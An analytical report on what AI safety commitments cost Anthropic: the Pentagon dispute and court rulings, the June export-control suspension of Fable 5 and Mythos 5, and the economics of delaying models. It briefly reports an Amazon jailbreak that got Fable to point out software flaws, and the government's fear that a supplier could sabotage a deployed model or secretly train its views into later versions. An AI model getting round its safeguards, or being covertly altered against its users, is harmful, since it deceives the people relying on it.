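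The effects of legal pressure are easier to see in companies' products than in their revenue. X changed its age checks during Ofcom's investigation, and OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens while it faced suits over harm to young users, though it may have had other reasons too. Safeguards can be cheaper than losing in court, so the threat of liability may lead companies to add them even without a visible fall in revenue. The changes so far mostly protect children and other users from harms that parents, journalists and regulators can see.

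A company that has to pay for safeguards has a reason to want its competitors to pay for them too. Levy reports that Meta quickly urged its rivals to adopt measures like those in its settlement. In its reply to the eight states, OpenAI asked for policies that cover "the entire AI industry — not just one company".

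## What did refusing the Pentagon's terms cost Anthropic, and what did it bring?

A government can also punish a company for its safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without human involvement. The Trump administration responded by trying to cut the company off from federal agencies and defence contractors. Anthropic sued, and the court records include much of the two sides' private correspondence.

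### The deadline

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

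Anthropic already let military customers use Claude in ways its commercial customers could not, such as for offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence. In autumn 2025, during talks about its new platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its remaining restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

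In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put the "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept it. If Anthropic refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a supplier from defence work on national security grounds. He said he could instead declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other.

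Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March.

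### OpenAI takes the work

The day before the deadline, Altman had told OpenAI's employees that he would push for the same two limits (Fortune, 2026). Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude with ChatGPT on the military's classified systems. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections, but it soon had to amend the agreement (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Altman said he shouldn't have rushed a deal that "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

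In a note to his staff, Amodei called the protections in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He runs a competitor to OpenAI, and he wrote the note before OpenAI amended the deal. He later apologised for the note, which also suggested that the administration was punishing Anthropic for not praising Trump.

If the wording of OpenAI's contract rules out the two uses, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI roughly what it had refused Anthropic, but if it only repeats what the law already forbids, the Pentagon got the terms it wanted from a different supplier. Either way, the military still had a frontier model after Anthropic's refusal.

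### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon objected to a private company deciding which lawful things the military may do, and said it would not let a supplier "insert itself into the chain of command". Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace Anthropic's management.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the military faces operational uncertainty if the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over lawful uses. For example, the supplier could object to how the system is being used partway through an operation.

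Two episodes support this worry. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, told the court that in a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders were willing to allow exceptions to their limits if the Pentagon called them in real time to get each one. If he described the offer accurately, it would have given Anthropic a say in individual operations, and in this respect would have intruded more than a ban without exceptions.

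The other episode concerned the US operation on 3 January to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports in the court record that Anthropic raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about Claude's role. Michael wrote that an executive's questions about a sensitive operation had raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of its tools.

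### What the emails add

In the summer, the court released the emails that Amodei and Michael exchanged from December to March. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, concludes from them that the dispute was over who decides how the military uses AI. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases". Amodei replied that his proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and that he wasn't second-guessing how the military operates.

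This reply is more convincing for weapons than for surveillance. Amodei thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. A manufacturer often knows better than its customer what a product can't safely do, and the objection would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough.

His objection to surveillance was partly about reliability too, since Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But he also argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That is a judgement about what the law should forbid, and the Pentagon has a fair point that a company has no special authority on that subject.

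Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's two limits would have restricted the military little in the short run. But "all lawful uses" would also cover anything that became lawful later, or that government lawyers decided was lawful already, while Anthropic's limits would have stayed the same.

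The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy AI from someone else. Amodei accepted this and repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The argument is a much weaker reason to call Anthropic a security threat. To support that claim, the Pentagon relied on the risk that Anthropic would interfere with Claude, perhaps during a war.

Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could do this to a model already in use. Once the Pentagon or its contractor has installed Claude, Anthropic can't change it, shut it down or see what people ask it. The usage limits existed only in the contract. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly train its own moral views into a later version. This is possible in principle, but the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left its distrust of Anthropic as the remaining difference.

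Michael's emails also make the fear of sabotage hard to believe. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally determined that Anthropic was a risk, Michael wrote to Amodei about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here." The next day he publicly denied that any negotiations were active, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports.

In June, a presidential memo required AI suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) mentions the memo as a further step against suppliers. The memo also suggests that the government could have addressed the risk of sabotage with a general rule, although it would still have had to trust suppliers to obey.

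### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and each has to be challenged in a different court, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. On 26 March Lin, in California, suspended the measures before her, including Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military AI while the United States was at war with Iran.

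The two courts eventually reached opposite results.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
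| Was it lawful to act before hearing Anthropic? | No | Yes, because of the urgency |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on 27 August | The Pentagon won 2-1 on 25 September |

Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" through the press and used the negotiations for its own public relations. The government replied that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin didn't believe this, because the Pentagon had accepted the two limits for about two years while clearing Anthropic for classified work, and Hegseth raised a designation only after the dispute became public.

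She also found that Hegseth had no authority to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The 2018 law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the buyer needs. In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using an old version forever.

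Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" referred to deceptive acts, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". But Anthropic had openly enforced the terms of a contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning matters well beyond Anthropic. Every AI developer trains its models and releases new versions, so the majority's definition could fit any of them. At the hearing in May, Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and that description applies to ChatGPT as much as to Claude. The majority was reasonably concerned that judges are badly placed to second-guess military risks. But if the ruling stands, any supplier that wants to keep a usage restriction has to consider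 that the Pentagon might treat it as a security threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

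For now, civilian agencies may buy Claude, and defence contractors may use it for work unrelated to the military. The Pentagon can keep it out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on those systems.

### What Anthropic lost

It isn't clear how much of the $200 million Anthropic lost. The Clearinghouse writes that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, but government lawyers told Lin that no federal contract had yet ended. The $200 million was also a maximum, and part of the two-year term had passed.

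By 10 September the Pentagon had moved about 90% of Anthropic's classified military work to other suppliers and expected to move the rest by the end of the month, Michael told reporters. Constantin (2026) also reports, in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, that Palantir's Maven, a military targeting system, had switched months earlier. Michael did not put a dollar value on these losses. These customers may be slow to return, because a department that has rebuilt its systems around another model has little reason to rebuild them again.

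Some contractors also left. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin said it would follow the president's direction and look to other suppliers. Another company, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic's executives told the court that customers had paused or wanted to renegotiate deals, including ones worth $15 million and $80 million.

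Customers may drop Claude even where the law allows them to use it. Anthropic told them in March that the designation applied only where Claude was a direct part of a Pentagon contract, and Microsoft's lawyers agreed that Microsoft could keep working with Anthropic on other projects. But a contractor that uses Claude throughout its business would have to prove that its military work doesn't involve Claude, and may find it cheaper to drop Claude altogether. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider doing so, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

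The executives' largest figure was a forecast. If the full measures stood, they expected Anthropic to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, as Babu and Thomas of Reuters also reported. Anthropic was asking a judge for emergency help at the time and had to show serious harm, so the executives had a reason not to estimate low.

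The table compares these sums with Anthropic's daily revenue, calculated from the quarterly figures the company later reported. In the table, "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion.

| Sum | Days of revenue, first quarter of 2026 | Days of revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million deal | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| $80 million in deals | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| $200 million Pentagon agreement | 3.8 | 1.1 |
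| $2 billion forecast loss | 38 | 11 |

Even at the first quarter's level, Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer. Losing everyone who did business with the Pentagon would have been a more serious threat. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) noted that Hegseth's ban, taken literally, would have stopped Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it needs to survive. Amazon, Anthropic's investor and cloud partner, also sells to the military.

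Anthropic knew about part of this danger when it refused. Hegseth had told its representatives on 24 February that he would prevent it from working with anyone affiliated with his department. After he announced the ban, Anthropic said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. It may have expected to win in court, and giving in could have damaged the trust of its staff and other customers. But it risked far more than the contract, so this is one of the clearest cases of an AI company keeping a commitment that could hurt its business. A smaller company, or one whose suppliers had taken Hegseth's words literally, might not have survived long enough for a judge to step in.

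Having a model the government wanted also protected Anthropic. In April it offered agencies access to Mythos, its new model unusually skilled at cybersecurity, and Amodei had what the company called "productive and constructive" talks at the White House. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Mythos around that time.

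### The rush to download Claude

Claude passed ChatGPT to become the top free app in Apple's US store on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, according to an article by Barbara Booth that LightSource republished. Anthropic said that more than a million people a day signed up in the following week, and that Claude became the top AI app in more than 20 countries. O'Brien and Toropin attribute the surge to people who sided with Anthropic's moral stance. Others campaigned for people to leave ChatGPT.

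The refusal also brought Anthropic a lot of free publicity. Many Americans had probably never heard of Claude before the president attacked the company that makes it. Some of the new users may have come out of curiosity rather than to support the refusal, and app rankings don't show how many.

Rankings and sign-ups also don't show how long the effect lasted. Apple's chart reflects recent downloads, so an app can top it while far more people continue to use a competitor. Someone can also sign up for Claude without cancelling ChatGPT. The available figures don't show how many of the new users still used Claude months later, how many paid for it, or how many ChatGPT subscribers cancelled because of the Pentagon deal.

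A million sign-ups a day for a week is seven million people. If one in twenty of them paid $20 a month, Anthropic would earn roughly $84 million more a year, less than half of the Pentagon agreement's full value. The upper limit, if all seven million paid, is about $1.7 billion a year, but that is extremely unlikely. Seven million is less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in late 2025.

The surge may have mattered more for its effect on OpenAI. In the two-company game, the careless company changes course when it loses customers to the careful one. OpenAI amended its Pentagon agreement within about a week of announcing it, while Claude was ahead of ChatGPT in the app store. OpenAI's employees and outside critics were also objecting, so customers were not the only source of pressure. But customers had an unusually good opportunity to exert it, because the difference between the companies was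 widely reported and easy to understand, and switching to Claude's free version cost nothing. Few safety commitments are as visible as a public refusal to help with autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

### Forecast losses and later growth

Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, but this growth is not evidence that the executives' forecast was wrong, let alone that defying the Pentagon was good for business.

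The forecast assumed that the full measures would stay in force, but Lin suspended most of them less than three weeks after Anthropic sued. When government lawyers argued that Anthropic was doing well and its valuation had risen, she replied that this reflected her injunction. The designation that the D.C. Circuit left in place covered a narrower set of customers.

Rapid growth can also hide a large loss. A company that earns $33 billion when it would otherwise have earned $36 billion has lost $3 billion. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have earned without the dispute.

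Most importantly, the growth began before Trump's order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that the company's run rate had more than doubled since the end of 2025, passing $19 billion by 3 March, up from about $14 billion a few weeks earlier. Trump had issued his order only four days before 3 March. New consumers could hardly have added $5 billion that quickly, since even seven million paying subscribers would have added only a third of that amount. Booth's article gives another cause, the rapid growth of Claude Code.

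The same caution applies to what happened in April, soon after the dispute, when Anthropic overtook OpenAI among Ramp's customers. Some businesses may have admired Anthropic's stand, while others were asking their lawyers whether they could still use Claude. Ramp's data cannot show how these reactions balanced out.

A better test would compare similar customers with and without Pentagon contracts. If the dispute hurt sales, use of Claude should have grown more slowly among those with contracts, and the gap should have narrowed after Lin's injunction. Consumers would need a separate comparison. Anthropic has the data to run these comparisons, but it also has an obvious interest in the results.

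The third-quarter figures also came too early to show the effect of the appeals court's decision. The court ruled on 25 September, five days before the quarter ended, and contractors who take their lawyers' advice to drop Claude will need time to replace it.

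## How else can a government that rejects a company's safety positions hurt it?

A government can stop buying from a company and, as the Pentagon tried to do, block some purchases by government contractors too. As a regulator, it can go further and forbid the company to sell to anyone. In June 2026, an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide.

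### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the Fable release several times, and the government did not object.

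Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards, and used it to get Fable to point out security flaws in software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. Axios reports that at least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

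The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. Another official told Politico, as quoted by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat.

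At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to technology inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone, though older Claude models stayed available.

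Commerce regularly sends private letters like this to companies that export chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Lutnick had relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. But the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic would have taken a big risk by leaving the models online until a judge could rule.

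Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June Commerce lifted the controls after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable returned the next day.

The product came back slightly worse for honest customers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for joint research.

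### How serious was the flaw?

Anthropic maintained from the start that the flaw was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the evening of the order, said that Fable had found a few simple, known vulnerabilities and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic later acknowledged that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. But all eight other models the company tested could write the same demonstration, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

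Anthropic chose and ran those tests itself. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, reached a similar conclusion. She told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Anthropic also says that testers at the Commerce Department agreed that both its old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

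On 14 June, a group of security leaders asked Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, in a letter to lift the order, according to SC Media. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the letter, which had nearly 150 signers by the time Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, who had worked on AI at the National Security Agency.

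The signers worried mainly about defenders, who use the same skills as attackers to find and repair flaws in their own software. Chris Wysopal, a signer and co-founder of the security company Veracode, told Roytburg that the normal response to a jailbreak is to tell the company and let it fix the problem (*Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, 2026).

The published evidence on the jailbreak favours Anthropic. Taking Fable away does little to stop an attacker who can get the same help from a weaker model. But officials may have had more than one jailbreak in mind.

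### A security concern or political hostility?

Mythos can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, so the government had good reason to care who used it. Officials had approved access for 111 organisations. Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. But the *Washington Post* reporting they summarise found that the episode had damaged officials' trust, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Fortune (2026) also cites reports of concern about unauthorised Chinese access.

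An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models a comparable threat because none had reached Mythos's level, and that any that did would also have to go through the administration.

There is also a good case that politics played a part. The order came less than four months after Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and it applied only to Anthropic. Until then, the administration had boasted about leaving AI exports alone. Two days after the order, Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon was right to throw Anthropic out. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that other companies would learn not to "screw with the White House."

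Both explanations are probably partly right. A purely hostile government would have had little reason to restore the models after 18 days, and hostility doesn't explain why at least six companies raised concerns. But a security concern alone doesn't explain the 90-minute deadline, or why officials restricted the models worldwide instead of allowing time to build a better filter. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Officials might have given a company they trusted more a few days to do that.

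Amazon's motives are also unclear. It sells models that compete with Claude, and one analyst told Roytburg that Amazon would often see Anthropic as the enemy. But Roytburg also reports that more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter came from its stake in Anthropic, so damaging the company would have cost Amazon a lot of money.

### What the suspension cost

The loss of sales was probably small. Fable had been available for less than four days, so few customers could have come to depend on it, and customers could go back to Claude Opus. Claude Code ran on models that the order did not cover.

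Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter. If Fable would have added 10% to that, an assumption used only to show scale, its 18-day suspension cost about $230 million, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. Fable returned on the first day of the third quarter, so the suspension did not directly reduce sales in that quarter, when Anthropic's growth slowed.

Investors were calm too. Oninvest reported that futures tied to Anthropic's expected share value fell about 4% in the first minutes and then more than recovered. *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives a fuller estimate. It compares FutureSearch's forecasts from before the order with those from 18 June, when both models were still offline, and from 1 July.

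| Forecast | Before the order | During the suspension | After it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share sale, median date | 20 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | November 2026 |
| Share sale, late end of the range | May 2027 | April 2028 | 2027 |
| Market value after 90 days, median | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion | about $1.1 trillion |
| Market value after 90 days, low end | $750 billion | $627 billion | about $720 billion |

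FutureSearch attributes the higher median value to SpaceX's successful share sale. It thinks the order mainly made bad outcomes worse, and that the low-end valuation recovered about three-quarters of its fall once Commerce lifted the controls. Its forecast for annual revenue stayed at $93 billion. These are one company's judgements, but Anthropic did price its shares on 18 November, a month before the June forecast's median date.

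A longer suspension could have done far more damage. While the order was in force, FutureSearch thought it might plausibly last until the end of January 2027. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for its new models, twice the price of Opus, and would have lost that income while its rivals released better models. Semafor pointed out that it is hard to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion when a key product isn't on the market.

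### Warnings that invite regulation

Anthropic had repeatedly said that models like Mythos were too dangerous to release to the general public. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that some observers blamed the order on these warnings, since a company that keeps calling its technology dangerous should expect the government to believe it. The article accepts the point but argues that it leaves out the government's wish to control a powerful technology.

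Gyges (2026) goes further in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, arguing that Anthropic directly asked for the order. A few days earlier, Amodei had published an essay calling for the government to have the power to block models that pose unacceptable risks. The technology writer M.G. Siegler thought Anthropic's complaints sounded like "regulation for thee, not for me".

But Amodei had attached conditions in the passage that Gyges quotes. The government would act in light of an outside assessment, only on four specified risks, and with protections against political favouritism. An unpublished letter that followed a 90-minute ultimatum falls far short of those conditions. Anthropic was therefore consistent in objecting to the order while still supporting a legal power to block models.

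Anthropic's timing weakens the complaint somewhat. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that called for a security review of advanced models. Anthropic publicly welcomed the order, then released Fable a week later, before the review process existed. According to The Decoder, this probably added to officials' frustration. The review was voluntary, but Anthropic wants the government to check models before release and could have waited for it.

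Anthropic tells investors in its S-1 that regulators "have and could continue to use our disclosures" to impose stricter requirements on it than on less transparent competitors (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*). A company that promises to publish the dangers of its own models therefore risks stricter regulation, in addition to the staff time that publishing takes.

### Pressure on the whole industry

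Some government pressure also applies to Anthropic's competitors, so it puts Anthropic at less of a disadvantage. For example, the June memo on military AI requires suppliers to get approval before they change a model that troops depend on.

That rule could slow ordinary safety work. If a company found a new jailbreak in a model that the military was using, it might need permission to change the model to block the jailbreak. That would be a bigger problem for a company that updates its safeguards often, although Anthropic had little military work left by the autumn. Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act does not cover purely military systems, so a European company that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract.

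The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry also extends beyond Anthropic. CBS News reported in October that the commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly seeking documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the commission was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives and had made similar demands of people at other AI companies. The commission would be using the inquiry for political ends if it pursued one company for lapses it overlooked in the others.

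### The political risks in the S-1

Anthropic warns investors that it might face enforcement that similar competitors do not, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. The filing lists investigations, selective use of the rules, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for staff. It also warns that export controls might return and that regulators might examine Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom on competition grounds. Nolan adds possible nationalisation to the political risks in the filing.

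Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of in an S-1, and The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) notes that warnings about changes in regulation are common. Anthropic's warnings deserve more weight than most because much of what they describe has already happened. For example, the company writes that its public positions "have attracted" criticism from influential political figures.

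Anthropic's S-1 states that the company has taken part in politics through contributions, advocacy and support for political organisations, and will probably continue. It also acknowledges that the rules Anthropic supports could slow the company's growth. The spending might win Anthropic allies in Congress, but it could also give an administration that dislikes those rules another reason to see the company as an opponent.

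Lansing suspects that Anthropic wants to write the rules itself. In 2024, the company opposed a California safety bill much stricter than the one it later endorsed, which became law. In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic was quietly promoting its own bill, under which the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people.

A company's largest competitors often oppose its safety positions too. In July 2026, Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, led by Nvidia's chief executive, that urged the government not to restrict models whose weights anyone can download. According to *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic was the only frontier company that declined to sign. It was still the most valuable startup in the world.

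### Officials and customers who still want Claude

Even during the suspension, some officials described Anthropic as valuable. David Sacks, by then an adviser to the administration, wrote that the administration valued Anthropic's technical capabilities and that the matter "should be easily resolved". The agreement that ended the suspension gave government testers more access to the company's models, which would have been of little use to an administration that only wanted to get rid of Anthropic.

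Trump's own tone has changed too quickly for Anthropic to plan around it safely. In September he mocked Amodei on social media as a "perfect little angel", but he also dined privately with him and included him in a summit of AI executives. In early November, Reuters reported, he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

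Governments and businesses abroad wanted Mythos to secure their own software. Anthropic opened an office in Seoul on 17 June, while the models were still offline, and has signed a cooperation agreement with the government of Singapore.

The same customers have seen how quickly they can lose access. Indian developers lost both models overnight, Constantin writes. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Roytburg that foreign customers might move to domestic alternatives, though he thought Europe had no real answer to the American models. The French company Mistral has been building models for defence, according to Constantin. In a client advisory, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

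Some of this harm falls on Anthropic's US competitors. A German bank that replaces Claude with ChatGPT still depends on a US company that Commerce could order to cut it off, even if the bank thinks such an order is less likely. OpenAI and Google therefore have reason to dislike such orders even when they target a competitor. A cautious foreign customer can also keep Claude and have a second supplier ready. Anthropic then keeps the contract but may get less of the work.

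## What does it cost to hold back a model?

Anthropic upset customers who had just started using Fable when it switched the model off in June on the government's orders, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported. When a company instead chooses to delay a new model, its customers keep the models they have, and the company mainly loses what they would have spent on the new one.

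### Adding up the cost

Suppose a new model would add 20%, or $3.36 billion, to quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion, roughly Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Delaying the model by six weeks of a 13-week quarter would lose about $1.6 billion of that added revenue. The lost profit would be smaller, because serving the extra customers would have required computing power. If that computing power cost half of the added revenue, the delay would reduce profit by about $0.8 billion. The 20% is only an assumption, and if the model added 5%, the lost revenue would be about $0.4 billion.

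Some existing customers may also switch to a rival that launches first. The table adds their lost spending to the $1.6 billion, on the assumption that they leave at the start of the delay and would otherwise have kept spending the same amount.

| Share of existing revenue that leaves | They return when the model launches | They return after a year | They return after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
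| None | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 1% | $1.6 billion | $2.2 billion | $2.9 billion |
| 5% | $1.9 billion | $4.9 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 10% | $2.3 billion | $8.3 billion | $15.0 billion |

Losing even a tenth of existing revenue adds less than $1 billion to the cost if customers come straight back, but losing 5% for two years costs more than four times as much as the wait itself. The cost could be higher still, because Anthropic's existing customers had increased their spending about ninefold in a year.

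Whether customers come back depends on how they use the model. A company like Figma, which already uses several AI suppliers, can try a new model the day it appears, but a contractor that has rebuilt its software around a competitor's model has much less reason to move again.

A delay can also push back every later model. The extreme case is that all of Anthropic's growth comes from new models and each arrives six weeks late. At the third quarter's growth rate, its revenue at any later date would then be about 16% lower. The real effect should be smaller, since customers also find new uses for old models and researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait.

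Idle computing capacity could be expensive too. Anthropic has $70 billion of spending commitments due within twelve months, or about $8 billion every six weeks. If a tenth of that were wasted, the company would lose $0.8 billion. But Anthropic was short of capacity in the third quarter, so it can probably use the chips for customers or other research. A delay might even let it buy less of the expensive short-notice capacity.

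The company can weigh these costs against those of the incidents it avoids. A delay that costs $1.6 billion breaks even if it lowers the chance of an $18 billion settlement like Meta's by about nine percentage points, or the chance of a $100 billion loss by 1.6 points. Six weeks of extra testing would have to be remarkably productive to achieve the nine-point reduction. The calculation leaves out harm the company wouldn't have to pay for.

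### The first Claude

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic was a startup of roughly 50 people with a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Amodei knew releasing it could bring the company fame and fortune, but he feared setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so he kept it for internal safety testing. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

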